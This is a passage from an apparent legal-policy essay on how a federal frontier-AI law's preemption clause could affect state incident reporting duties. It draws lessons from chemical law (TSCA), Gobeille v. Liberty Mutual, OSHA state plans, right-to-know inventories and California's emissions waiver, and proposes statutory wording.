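Suppose New York resumes issuing permits but requires each operator to report every training run above 10^26 operations within 30 days. This condition imposes duty C through a building permit. Paragraph 2 removes the carve-out's protection, so the outcome depends on the act's main preemption clause. Under the bare ceiling, the condition would be preempted. New York could argue that developers who object can build elsewhere, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar maneuver in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. Under a federal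 floor, the condition would survive like any other state reporting duty.

The condition would also work badly in practice, because the operator is often a cloud company that may not know how many operations a customer's training run has used. The federal duty falls on the developer, who has that information.

If New York says it needs the reports to forecast electricity demand, it can ask the operator for expected monthly demand and how quickly the building can reduce it, a request that paragraph 1 protects. It can also ask what share of the power goes to training, since paragraph 2 covers only duties to disclose facts about "a particular AI model". That figure matters to grid planners because an operator can usually pause a training run more easily than a service that people are using. The answer would also help the state decide whether a building that only trains models counts as a data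 center under Hochul's order.

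## Chemicals: the Toxic Substances Control Act of 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act is the closest existing model of a federal law that limits how strictly states can regulate but leaves their reporting requirements in place. It regulates chemicals in industry and in many consumer products. Congress passed it in 1976 and rewrote much of it in June 2016 with the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. Under the amended act, a decision by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can override a state's ban on a chemical, but states can usually still require companies to report on it.

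### When a federal decision blocks a state

The preemption rules are in section 18 of the act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. Three kinds of federal decision stop a state from adopting a rule or continuing to enforce one:

- If EPA requires companies to test a chemical, a state may not require testing that is reasonably likely to produce the same information.
- If EPA finds that a chemical does not present an unreasonable risk, or issues a final rule restricting it, a state may not restrict it.
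- If EPA requires notice before a company puts a chemical to a significant new use, a state may not require notice of that use.

A federal decision preempts state law only once it takes effect, and only for the hazards and uses that EPA considered. If EPA restricts a solvent in paint stripper and leaves glue out of its evaluation, a state can still ban the solvent in glue. A similar rule in the FRONTIER Act would close the gap between its ban on state laws and the federal duties it imposes.

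A finding of no unreasonable risk can leave a chemical unrestricted everywhere, because it blocks state restrictions and imposes no federal ones. This resembles *Durnell*, where EPA's approval of a label without a cancer warning blocked a state duty to add one. But section 18 protects injured people much better than the pesticide law does. It expressly preserves suits for negligence, product liability and "failure to warn", and provides that EPA's evaluations do not decide such a suit for either side.

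Repeating a long toxicity study is expensive, but sending an existing result to a second office costs little. Congress could adapt the rule on testing to AI by stopping states from ordering a developer to repeat a federally required test for dangerous capabilities, while still letting them ask for the results.

### The pause, and formaldehyde

Section 18 also limits states while EPA is still evaluating a chemical. Once EPA defines the scope of its evaluation of a high-priority chemical, no state may adopt a new restriction on the uses and hazards within that scope. The pause ends when EPA publishes the evaluation or when its deadline passes, whichever comes first. States can keep enforcing restrictions they adopted before EPA defined the scope.

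The pause came from the Senate's bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Preemption in Proposed Amendments to the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2015) warned that it could last up to several years. The best argument for it is that a company should not have to reformulate a product for one state just before EPA sets a national rule. That argument depends on EPA finishing reasonably soon, and with formaldehyde, a carcinogen used in furniture and textiles, it did not:

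- December 2019: EPA designates formaldehyde a high priority, which starts a three-year deadline that EPA can extend by six months
- September 2020: EPA announces the scope, and the pause begins
- June 2023: the latest possible deadline passes, and the pause ends
- January 2025: EPA publishes its evaluation and finds an unreasonable risk
- January 2027: a final rule is normally due, though EPA can extend this deadline too

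States therefore could not adopt new restrictions within the evaluation's scope for up to 33 months. The evaluation led to no federal rule in that time, though separate federal limits already applied to pressed wood. EPA does not appear to have issued the final rule by early December 2026, more than six years after the pause began.

If the pause had lasted until EPA published its evaluation instead of ending automatically, it would have run for 52 months. EPA met the deadline for one of its first ten evaluations and for none of the next 20, which included formaldehyde. The pause did not apply to the first ten, because EPA had selected them under a different provision.

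During the pause, states could still require companies to report their use of formaldehyde. An AI act that paused state reporting requirements while a federal office studied the subject would be much harder to justify, because the office would need those reports for its study.

### The reporting exception

Section 18 preserves any state rule that "implements a reporting, monitoring, or other information obligation" that EPA or another federal law does not otherwise require. A state reporting duty that duplicates a federal one falls outside this exception but usually survives, because the only information duties section 18 bans are duplicate testing and duplicate notices of new uses. EPA issues its general reporting rules under a different section of the act, and section 18 does not expressly stop a state from asking for the same facts. The exception mainly helps a state answer the claim that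 its reporting duty obstructs federal policy.

The words "otherwise required" could still cause problems when a federal rule exists but companies do not yet have to file. EPA issued a reporting rule for PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals", in October 2023 (Bergeson 2026, *What Is Happening with EPA’s TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule*), but has since postponed the filing dates. In August 2026 the Senate rejected a Democratic attempt to prevent another delay (Borst 2026, *Senate blocks move to scrap new PFAS reporting deadline*). Minnesota enacted its own PFAS reporting duty in 2023. A company could argue that federal law already requires much of the information Minnesota requires, although EPA has not yet collected it.

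A state can also copy a federal requirement exactly, but its penalties may not be harsher than the federal ones. If the state fines a company first, EPA can add only enough to bring the total up to the federal maximum. The same limit in an AI reporting statute would address developers' fear of paying twice for one late incident report.

### Older state laws and waivers

Section 18 protects older state laws through two cutoff dates. States may continue to enforce restrictions they placed on a specific chemical before 22 April 2016. They may also take new action under any state law in effect on 31 August 2003. The second rule is broader, because it lets California keep listing new chemicals under Proposition 65, its 1986 law requiring warnings about toxic substances.

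Either kind of date would avoid the FRONTIER Act's dispute over the word "new", but the two would affect New York differently. If Congress protected only requirements that existed on 1 January 2027, New York could enforce the RAISE Act as it stood then. If Congress protected "any action taken under a State law in effect on 1 January 2027", New York's office could also add reporting requirements later by regulation.

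A state with a newer law can ask EPA for a waiver. EPA must exempt a state from the pause if the state's rule would not unduly burden interstate commerce or violate federal law, and the state's concern has a basis in peer-reviewed science. It must also exempt a state that acted early enough, usually by the time EPA published the scope. If EPA does not answer within 110 days, the waiver takes effect ten days later.

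A waiver from a final federal decision is harder to get. The state must show "compelling conditions" and sound science, and must also meet the tests on commerce and federal law. Even then, EPA may refuse. EPA has 180 days to decide, but the state does not automatically get a waiver if EPA misses that deadline.

No state appears to have obtained either kind of waiver. That may mean only that states rarely needed one, since EPA has made few final decisions and the pause covered few chemicals. If an AI reporting statute based waivers on evidence, a state that wanted incident reports would first have to prove the danger, even though the reports might be its best source of proof.

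### Sharing company secrets by agreement

Before 2016, EPA could share confidential company data with few people outside the federal government and its contractors, as Denison (2018) explained in *EDF comments fault EPA for deviating from the law*. Section 14 of the act now provides that EPA "shall" disclose the data to a state, local or tribal government that asks in writing, needs the data to administer or enforce a law, and has an agreement with EPA to protect it.

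EPA's *Access to Toxic Substances Control Act Confidential Business Information* (2018) explains what the agreement should cover. A state should train the employees who will see the data, have them sign confidentiality agreements and keep a list of their names. It should store the documents in locked rooms or cabinets, secure electronic copies and track every copy. It also needs legal authority comparable to EPA's, including:

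- an exemption from its public-records law for confidential business information
- a chance for the company to object before the state releases anything, and to appeal to a court
- the power to hold employees accountable for leaks

A state can get its safeguards approved in advance and then send a short request when it needs data. EPA must notify the company 15 days before handing over the data. The company can sue, but a lawsuit does not automatically stop disclosure to a state, although it would stop most other disclosures. Anyone who deliberately leaks the data faces up to a year in prison.

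Fifteen days would be far too long for a report about stolen model weights. Section 14 has a faster procedure for emergencies, under which EPA must give the data to state health or environmental officials, doctors or first responders who reasonably suspect an emergency and ask for it. They can sign a confidentiality agreement afterward if the company wants one, and EPA notifies the company after the disclosure. An AI act could combine the two procedures:

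"The Secretary shall give a report under this Act to any State agency that requests it in writing to administer or enforce a law and has agreed to protect it. In an emergency, the agency may receive the report at once and sign the agreement afterward."

Unlike the FRONTIER Act, this would let California's emergency office receive incident reports directly.

It is unclear how often states have used section 14. ECOS (2018), the association of state environmental agencies, asked EPA to set timelines for answering requests and to clarify how much a state could tell the public when it based a regulation on secret data, including whether it could use a chemical's generic name in place of its exact one. The statute still sets no deadline for EPA to respond to an ordinary request. ECOS (2025) was still pressing for companies to justify their confidentiality claims properly. EPA filed paperwork on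 the access program in 2026, so the program still exists, but this doesn't show that many states rely on it. An AI act should set a deadline for the federal office to reply and specify which facts a state may publish.

### Attempts to amend the act

Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee released a draft revision of the act in January 2026. EWG's *How a new House bill could gut state protections from harmful chemicals* (2026) argues that the draft would leave section 18 unchanged but push EPA toward weaker findings, which could override stronger state laws. EWG is an advocacy group that opposes the draft, and its examples are hypothetical, but the mechanism it describes is real. In December 2025, EPA changed its method for assessing formaldehyde, nearly doubling the amount it considers safe to inhale. According to EWG, a weak federal rule based on that method could end New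 York's ban on formaldehyde in children's products.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion draft of legislation to modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) might also widen preemption more directly, through a cross-reference. Section 18 blocks state restrictions once EPA makes "the determination described in" a subsection on final decisions, which is currently a finding that a chemical does not present an unreasonable risk. The draft would delete the words that limit the subsection to such findings. Read literally, section 18 would then also block state restrictions when EPA finds that a chemical does present such a risk, perhaps years before any federal rule restricts it. A court could avoid that result by relying on the heading in section 18, which refers to chemicals "found not to present an unreasonable risk or restricted." AI drafters should check every definition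 that a preemption clause borrows, because a later amendment to the definition can change what the clause preempts.

The Senate's draft of February 2026 is narrower. *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Wiley, found that the draft focuses on new chemicals and does not significantly change how EPA evaluates existing ones. It would also extend EPA's power to charge fees by 20 years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026).

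Congress has postponed both sets of changes. It extended EPA's power to charge fees only until 11 December 2026 (Bergeson 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably not make more substantive changes.

### A reporting exception for AI

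The chemicals exception would work differently in an AI reporting law. Section 18 mainly displaces state restrictions, so a state that loses its power to ban a chemical can still find out who uses it. A ceiling in an AI reporting law would displace the state reports themselves, and the exception would then decide which of them survive. It would need more precise wording, such as:

"Nothing in this Act affects a State's power to require a frontier developer to report or disclose information that the developer does not currently have to report under this Act."

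The word "currently" avoids the PFAS problem, since a federal rule with a postponed filing date would not displace a state duty.

Suppose the federal act has the bare ceiling and requires reports on stolen model weights and large training runs, but not on computing clusters. Under duty B, a state could still require reports on incidents outside the federal definition, but it probably could not require reports on stolen weights, because the exception depends on whether the developer must report the information, regardless of who receives it. The state could argue that federal law does not require anyone to tell California about a theft, but that is the weaker reading. Under duty C, the state could keep a register of clusters but not a register of training runs that covered the same facts as the federal one.

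This result is acceptable only if the state can see the federal reports. Congress could add a second sentence:

"This Act displaces a State reporting duty only after the Secretary has offered the State, on reasonable terms, a copy of each corresponding federal report within 24 hours of receiving it."

| State duty | First sentence alone | Both sentences |
|---|---|---|
| B. Report stolen weights | Probably ends | Survives until the Secretary offers copies |
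| B. Report incidents outside the federal definition | Survives | Survives |
| C. Register training runs | Ends where it covers the same facts | Survives until the Secretary offers copies |
| C. Register computing clusters | Survives | Survives |

An offer is enough to displace a state's reporting duty, so a state could not keep the duty by refusing a reasonable agreement. Developers would have to check which states had received an offer, but the Secretary could publish a list. The condition would also give a federal office that wanted a single national system a reason to share its reports quickly.

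The exception would also protect states if the federal rules later became weaker. If the Secretary stopped requiring reports on training runs, developers would no longer "currently have to report" them, and any state register still in law would apply again.

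## Health data: Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual

The chemicals act expressly preserves most state reporting duties. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which governs pensions and other benefits that private employers offer, has no such exception. In *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–2 that ERISA barred Vermont from requiring employers' health plans to report medical claims, even though no federal agency was collecting the same records. Under that ruling, a federal law can bar states from regulating reporting itself.

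### Vermont's order to Blue Cross

Vermont keeps an all-payer claims database, which gathers records from nearly everyone who pays for health care in the state. Each claim records the patient, the treatment, the diagnosis, and what the insurer and the patient paid (Fiedler and Young 2020, *Federal Policy Options to Realize the Potential of APCDs*). States use these databases to compare prices and find waste. Minnesota, for example, concluded from its data that about two-thirds of emergency-room visits were for conditions that doctors could have treated just as well outside a hospital.

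Many large employers self-insure, meaning they pay their employees' medical claims themselves and hire an insurance company to process them. Liberty Mutual's plan covered more than 80,000 people nationwide, including 137 in Vermont. Vermont required reports only from plans with at least 200 members in the state, so Liberty Mutual's plan did not have to file one itself. But Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts, which processed the plan's claims, served several thousand Vermonters and had to report on all of them.

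In August 2011 Vermont ordered Blue Cross to hand over its files, threatening a fine of up to $2,000 a day and a suspension of up to six months from doing business in the state. Liberty Mutual, concerned about its members' confidentiality, told Blue Cross not to comply and sued. Liberty Mutual lost in the trial court but won on appeal.

### Why the majority treated reporting as protected

ERISA preempts all state laws that "may now or hereafter relate to any employee benefit plan". Almost any law relates to a benefit plan in some way, so the Supreme Court had narrowed the phrase in earlier cases. Under those cases, ERISA preempts a state law that applies only to benefit plans or depends on their existence. It also preempts a law that governs "a central matter of plan administration" or interferes with nationally uniform administration. Vermont's law applied to every kind of payer, so the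 dispute was about plan administration.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, reasoned that ERISA protects the benefits an employer has promised rather than guaranteeing any particular health benefit. It does so by requiring plans to keep records, explain their terms to members and file annual reports with the Labor Department. He therefore considered reporting central to running a plan and concluded that Vermont had intruded on it. Kennedy also objected to the burden of many state regimes. Justia's *Gobeille v. Liberty Mut. Ins. Co* (2016) summarizes his point that even parallel state rules can be costly for a plan.

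Vermont answered that Liberty Mutual had not proved any cost. The majority replied that a plan can claim preemption before it faces conflicting duties and the resulting costs. Vermont also argued that its law was meant to improve health care, whereas ERISA's reports help the government check that plans are sound. The majority held that this difference in purpose did not save a state law that directly regulated a basic function of the plan.

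The Court relied partly on the Labor Department's powers, including some it had not used. The department could demand more information from plans or excuse them from reporting, and it had already excused some self-insured health plans from the annual financial report. Kennedy wrote that such decisions belonged to federal authorities. As in *Durnell*, a federal choice to require less helped stop a state from adding its own requirements. Yet the federal government had argued that Vermont's law should survive, as Mann noted in *Opinion analysis*.

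The Affordable Care Act of 2010 added reporting duties to ERISA, along with a savings clause that limited the Act's own effect on state law, but the clause did not help Vermont. The Court found no need to interpret it, because ERISA's older reporting provisions preempted Vermont's law by themselves. The same could happen with AI if Congress enacted a ceiling on state reporting and later added federal duties with a clause beginning "Nothing in this Act preempts". The old ceiling could still block the states unless Congress amended it.

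### Breyer's remedy and Ginsburg's dissent

Justice Stephen Breyer joined the majority but wrote separately to warn that, without preemption, self-insured plans could face 50 or more conflicting sets of reporting rules. He also suggested two ways for states to get the data. The Labor Department could write federal reporting requirements that met the states' needs, including some questions for particular states, or it could authorize a state to collect its own data and pass a copy to the department.

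The first route depended on the Labor Department, which had neither the resources nor the desire to run a national claims database, according to *A Modest Proposal for Fixing Gobeille* in the Yale Journal on Regulation. The second route was legally uncertain. At oral argument, Justice Antonin Scalia, who died before the decision, said, "It isn't clear that a Federal agency can eliminate preemption" just by giving permission, according to the journal's *The Labor Department and Liberty Mutual v. Gobeille*.

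Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor. She noted that the federal form asked for a plan's yearly totals in a few boxes, while Vermont required data on each claim. She would have required Liberty Mutual to show what compliance cost, since Blue Cross already held the records on its computers. She also found it "unsettling" to leave states dependent on "a federal agency's grace".

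On this record, Ginsburg had the better argument about the burden. Fiedler and Young note that many insurers already send nearly identical data to commercial databases, so one more recipient may add little work. Breyer's concern was still reasonable, because making a company rearrange the same data for each state creates extra work that helps nobody.

Under *Gobeille*, a state may not require a self-insured health plan to report what it spends, but it may adopt some heavier rules that raise the plan's costs. In *Rutledge v. Pharmaceutical Care Management Association* (2020), the Court unanimously let Arkansas regulate what drug-benefit managers pay pharmacies, even though health plans could end up paying more.

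### How much data the states lost

Self-insured employer plans had supplied about 20% of Vermont's database, according to Ginsburg's dissent. Fiedler and Young found that self-insured plans nationally covered 61% of people with employer insurance, or about a third of everyone with coverage. In 2016, The Incidental Economist's *The Supreme Court's wrongheaded decision in Gobeille* predicted that the databases would lose about two-thirds of the data they hoped for. That estimate was probably too high for the databases as a whole, because they also include Medicare, Medicaid and ordinary insurance.

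Voluntary reporting did not fill the gap. By 2020 Maryland received data on 25% to 30% of people in self-insured plans, and Massachusetts on about 25%. Maryland's figure overstates voluntary reporting because most of its data came from government employers, which states can still require to report because ERISA does not cover their plans. No national count exists, but the State All Payer Claims Databases Advisory Committee's *Report with Recommendations Under Section 735* (2021) found that submissions of commercial claims had "fallen precipitously across states".

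The databases remain useful. A RAND study obtained figures from nine states, where the median database covered 77% of the state's population and coverage ranged from 34% to 85%. The study was published with *Linking State Health Care Data to Inform Policymaking* (2022), from ASPE, the federal health department's planning office.

But a database without self-insured plans gives a poor picture of large employers. In firms with at least 200 workers, 80% of those with employer coverage were in such plans, compared with 17% in smaller firms. The private employers that volunteered data included universities and health systems, which already had an interest in the research.

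Companies that process claims were also an obstacle. Witnesses told the advisory committee that some of them charged high fees for sending data to the states, and that many had a business interest in selling the data themselves. Before 2016 these companies could send a state one file with all their commercial claims, but the ruling gave them the extra work of identifying the self-insured plans and removing the ones that did not want to take part.

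Voluntary reporting would probably work even less well for AI incidents than for routine medical bills, which employers have little reason to hide. The more embarrassing an AI accident is, the more reason its developer has not to report it.

### A common format without a duty to file

In 2016 the APCD Council, a partnership between a University of New Hampshire institute and an association of health data organizations, began combining the states' formats into one. It worked with state officials, insurers and data vendors to produce the Common Data Layout, which gives each item the same name, definition and position in the file. Congress took up the idea in December 2020, giving the Labor Department one year to establish a standard format for voluntary reporting to state databases.

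The advisory committee recommended the Common Data Layout. A state with extra questions would add them at the end or ask for a separate file, so the main file would stay the same in every state. The committee also wanted a standard form on which employers could agree to take part. It doubted that voluntary reporting would succeed, and suggested judging it by whether the states had data on at least 80% of insured people within three years. If they did not, the government could consider making reporting compulsory or collecting the missing data itself.

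The RAND study found that by May 2022 only Virginia and California had adopted the layout, and Congress had not funded the grants it had authorized for state databases. It is unclear whether the Labor Department ever issued the official format.

The layout addressed Breyer's complaint about conflicting forms, but employers could still refuse to file. States also had little reason to pay for changing their systems, since adopting the format did not restore their power to collect the data. Fiedler and Young proposed that the federal government let states that used a uniform format require reports from self-insured plans again. They preferred a national database that shared its data with the states, but considered restoring state collection a fairly simple fallback.

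### Incident reports under a "relates to" clause

Suppose Congress passes an act that requires frontier developers to maintain a safety program, keep records and send the Commerce Department a yearly count of incidents. The act includes the clause "This Act supersedes any State law that relates to a frontier developer's safety program," but it does not mention incident reports required by states.

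Duty B, the duty to report incidents to a state office, would probably be preempted. A developer would argue that recording and reporting accidents is central to a safety program, and the federal reporting duty would support that argument. California could answer that it needs prompt details to warn hospitals, while the Commerce Department wants annual statistics. *Gobeille* makes that a weak defense, because Vermont also had a different purpose and wanted much more detail than the federal form. The low cost to developers of a one-page report would not help California either.

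Congress wrote ERISA's preemption clause in 1974, 24 years before Maryland created the first all-payer claims database. A broad clause in an AI act could likewise displace reporting systems that states have not yet created, even if its sponsors did not intend this. It could also threaten general laws, such as those that require any company to tell residents when hackers steal their personal data. A court might find such a law's effect on AI safety programs too remote for preemption, but Vermont's law was general too. Congress should name the state duties it wants to end and avoid the phrase "relates to".

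If the objection is to the burden of different forms, Congress can write the common form suggested earlier into the act:

"(1) A State may require a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident on the common form that the Secretary publishes, and may add up to five questions about effects in that State. (2) Until the Secretary publishes the form, a State may use its own. (3) The Secretary's power to require information does not displace a State reporting duty."

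Paragraph 1 makes the form compulsory wherever a state imposes the duty, whereas the health-data format was never compulsory. Paragraph 2 prevents a slow federal office from blocking state reports. Paragraph 3 addresses the majority's reliance on the Labor Department's unused powers. The limit on extra questions matters because 50 long attachments would recreate the problem the form is meant to solve.

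Sponsors who insist on a federal ceiling could use Breyer's other idea and let states collect reports under federal authority:

"The Secretary shall authorize any State that asks to collect incident reports under this Act on the common form. The authorization takes effect after 60 days unless the Secretary refuses in writing because the State cannot protect the reports."

These words would settle Scalia's doubt about the agency's power. They would also reduce the dependence that worried Ginsburg, because the Secretary could not block a request by ignoring it.

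| Approach | Who receives the incident reports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "Relates to" clause alone | Probably no state; the Commerce Department receives yearly totals | Nobody outside the company has to receive prompt details |
| Voluntary reports to states | States that developers choose to tell | Developers can withhold the worst incidents |
| Compulsory common form | Every state that imposes the duty | States may still define an incident differently |
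| Federal authorization | States that ask and can protect the reports | The Secretary can refuse, and a state may have to sue |

The case for a common form is stronger for AI than it was for health insurance. Vermont wanted a continuous supply of detailed records on thousands of people, and each state had built its database around a different format. The three frontier AI laws already require nearly the same short report, and a federal office could publish a common form before the states build incompatible systems around their own forms.

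## Shared administration in workplace, chemical and car-emission law

In *Gobeille*, Breyer suggested that states could collect reports under federal authority. There are models for this in workplace safety, chemical storage and car emissions, where Congress has for decades let federal and state governments share the work, an arrangement known as cooperative federalism. The statutes in these three areas differ in how much a state's role depends on federal permission. The dispute over California's car rules in 2025 and 2026 shows how insecure that permission can be.

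### State plans for workplace safety

Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a standard set by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) displaces state standards on the same hazard. A state can regain the power to set its own if the Secretary of Labor approves its plan. In *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992), the Supreme Court applied this reading of the act to displace parts of Illinois's licensing rules for hazardous-waste workers. States may still regulate hazards that no federal standard covers.

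OSHA's *State Jurisdiction and State Plans* reproduces the test for approving a state plan, which requires standards and enforcement "at least as effective" as the federal ones, qualified staff, adequate funds and the power to inspect workplaces without advance notice. For at least three years after approval, OSHA may keep enforcing its own standards alongside the state. If the Secretary of Labor then finds that the plan works in practice, the federal standards the plan covers stop applying in that state.

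Employers in states with their own plans must still report to the Secretary "as if the plan were not in effect", so the federal government keeps receiving their data. Under the federal regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Injury and illness recording and reporting requirements*, states must use the federal tests for which injuries employers record and how they record them. States may go further in other ways if OSHA agrees. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the examples of a shorter deadline for reporting deaths and severe injuries, or a duty to report other types of incident. California gives employers at most eight hours to report that a worker has been hospitalized with a serious injury, while the federal rule allows 24. OSHA collects employers' electronic injury records itself and makes them available to the states that run plans.

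The federal government pays up to half the cost of each state plan, a total of $120 million in fiscal year 2026, according to OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. Twenty-two plans apply to private and public employers, and seven apply only to public ones. Together they cover over 40% of American workers. In fiscal year 2025, state plans conducted 38,335 inspections, or 56% of the national total, and OSHA conducted 30,283.

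It is harder to measure whether the plans protect workers as well as OSHA does. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA Has Not Determined If State OSH Programs Are at Least as Effective* (2011) found that OSHA had no method for testing whether state plans were at least as effective as the federal program, the standard they must meet for approval. Morantz's *Has Devolution Injured American Workers?* compared construction sites under state and federal enforcement, using data from 1987 to 1998. State inspectors cited fewer violations and collected lower fines for each one. States with plans had lower death rates but more reported nonfatal injuries. Employers under federal enforcement may have hidden more of their minor injuries, or the two styles of enforcement may prevent different accidents. A count of AI incident reports would be just as ambiguous, since a rise could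 mean more accidents or more honest reporting by developers.

OSHA can withdraw its approval of a state plan after notice and a hearing, and the state can appeal to a federal court. The threat of withdrawal can be enough to make a state comply. In April 2022 the Department of Labor proposed to revoke Arizona's final approval because the state had not adopted adequate penalties and several federal standards. Arizona addressed the deficiencies, and OSHA left the plan in place (*US Department of Labor announces plan to withdraw proposal to reconsider, revoke*, 2023). States can also choose to end their own plans. California's governor moved to end that state's plan in 1987, but the state restored the funding within two years.

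### Chemical inventories under the right-to-know law

States need no approval under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. Congress passed it after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. A facility that stores more than a set amount of a hazardous chemical, 10,000 pounds in most cases, must file an inventory by 1 March each year with a state emergency commission, a local planning committee and the local fire department. EPA designs the form but does not collect the completed forms.

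If enough of a listed chemical escapes the site, the company must notify the state and local bodies immediately and follow up in writing. This duty applies even if no one is hurt, unlike most of the incident duties in the three frontier AI laws.

The act also uses dual filing. Certain factories send the same report of their yearly toxic releases to EPA and to their state. In states that have joined EPA's data exchange, one electronic submission satisfies both duties.

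Section 321 provides that the act does not preempt any state or local law, with one qualification for safety data sheets, which describe a chemical's hazards. A state that passed a data-sheet law after August 1985 must use the federal content and format, but it can ask for more information on attached sheets. Congress combined a full savings clause with a common form 30 years before *Gobeille*.

The public can ask to see the chemical inventories. A company can have the exact location of a chemical withheld from the public, but firefighters can still see it. The same rule would suit the location of a computing cluster.

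The weak point is money, because Congress provided little for the state commissions and local committees, and many states charge filing fees to cover the cost. There is no national measure of how well the local committees use the information they receive, but a disaster in West, Texas, showed what can go wrong. In April 2013 a fertilizer depot there caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people, most of them emergency responders. The company had told the state that it stored up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, but the US Chemical Safety Board found that the volunteer firefighters had not trained for a fire there and probably did not know that the chemical could detonate. A state office that receives AI incident reports would likewise need someone who can understand them and warn the right people.

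### California's waiver for car emissions

The Clean Air Act lets one state, California, ask to set stricter emission standards for new cars than the federal ones. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own standards because carmakers feared a patchwork of rules, but it made an exception for California, which had begun controlling air pollution statewide a decade before the federal government. In *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, U.S. District Judge Beryl Howell describes how the exception works.

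California first determines that its standards are, "in the aggregate, at least as protective" as the federal ones. EPA must then grant a waiver unless it finds one of the following:

- California's determination is arbitrary.
- The state does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions".
- The standards are inconsistent with the act's federal rules, which require carmakers to have enough time to develop the technology.

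Since 1977, other states have been able to adopt California's standards without a waiver of their own. Their rules must be identical to California's, and carmakers must get two years to prepare. A carmaker therefore faces at most two sets of standards, no matter how many states adopt California's.

By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted some of California's standards. California's air regulator estimated that the states following its rules accounted for about 40% of new cars and other light vehicles. EPA had granted more than 100 waivers and had refused only one in full. The federal government borrowed most of its first emission standards from California, which also required onboard diagnostic devices in new cars two years before Congress did.

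The waiver comes with no federal grant, so California pays for its own program, partly with fees from manufacturers. Carmakers certify their vehicles with both EPA and the California Air Resources Board, so each agency holds its own test data. The advantage of this design for an AI statute is that one state can try a stricter rule without companies having to follow 50 different ones.

### Permission granted, withdrawn and repealed

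For most of its history the waiver was routine. The trouble began when California used it to limit greenhouse gases and require electric cars:

- **2008 and 2009:** EPA refuses California's greenhouse-gas waiver, then grants it under a new president
- **January 2013:** EPA grants a waiver for a wider package of clean-car rules
- **September 2019:** EPA withdraws parts of the 2013 waiver
- **March 2022:** EPA restores them
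- **June 2025:** Congress and President Trump repeal three newer waivers, including one for a rule that would end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035
- **June and July 2026:** EPA sends six more waivers to Congress for possible repeal

Carmakers design vehicles years ahead, so these reversals hurt them as well as the state. After the 2019 withdrawal, Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to keep cutting emissions, partly because they had already invested in cleaner cars.

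The 2025 repeal is harder to reverse than the 2019 withdrawal. Congress used the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets it cancel a recent federal regulation with a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes. An agency may not reissue a canceled regulation in "substantially the same form" unless Congress passes a new law. A later president could therefore restore the 2013 waiver but cannot easily restore the three that Congress repealed.

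EPA had always treated a waiver as a decision on one state's application, a type of decision the 1996 act does not cover. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, agreed, and so did the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules. The Senate majority adopted its own procedural ruling and passed the resolutions anyway.

California and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed them. The states argue that the repeal violated the 1996 act, the separation of powers and principles of federalism, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*. In September 2025, the federal government asked the court to dismiss the case, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Vehicle Emissions Standards*. Much of the litigation since then has been over which trade groups may join the case, and in July 2026 the Ninth Circuit sent part of that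 question back to the trial court. The case was still pending in November.

California has done better so far in its suit over the 2026 submissions. On 2 September, Howell temporarily blocked EPA from sending Congress the first four of those waivers and ordered the agency to restore the earlier position (Shepardson (2026), in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). She objected that EPA told Congress the waivers were regulations but would not accept the consequences of that label. Shepardson (2026), in *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*, reported on 4 November that senior Republican senators wanted an appeals court to reverse her, arguing that she interfered with the Senate's power over its own procedures and ignored the 1996 act's ban on judicial review. The Senate had not voted on the waivers by then and had effectively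 run out of time.

Congress can end a waiver by passing an ordinary law, and critics fairly object that California's standards affect drivers in other states who cannot vote in California. But a state cannot plan a reporting system around permission that may change with each president. The waivers in the chemicals act have the same weakness, and so would the FRONTIER Act's opt-in for state attorneys general.

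### What Congress may not order

Congress can invite or pay states to run a federal program, but it cannot order them to. This rule against commandeering is the principle behind *Murphy* and rests on two earlier Supreme Court cases.

In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to three, a federal provision that required states either to regulate low-level radioactive waste as Congress directed or to take ownership of it. The Court objected that both options were orders to a state government. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that, under such orders, voters may blame state officials for decisions that Congress made. The Court upheld the statute's financial incentives. It also approved of laws that let a state choose between regulating to federal standards and having federal law take over, citing the workplace-safety act as an example.

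*Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule to individual officials. A federal gun law required local police chiefs to check the backgrounds of handgun buyers until a national system was ready. The Court held 5–4 that Congress could not make them do this, even temporarily. Breyer pointed out in dissent that Switzerland, Germany and the European Union have their member governments carry out central laws, partly to preserve local control. His argument has some force, since a federal government that cannot use state officials may build a larger bureaucracy.

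An AI act could not require each state to establish an office to investigate incident reports, but it could direct the Secretary to pay half the cost of any state office that agrees to investigate them. The grant must leave states a real choice. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their existing Medicaid money, more than a tenth of an average state's budget, for refusing to expand the program. A share of a small AI office's costs would be a far smaller part of a state's budget.

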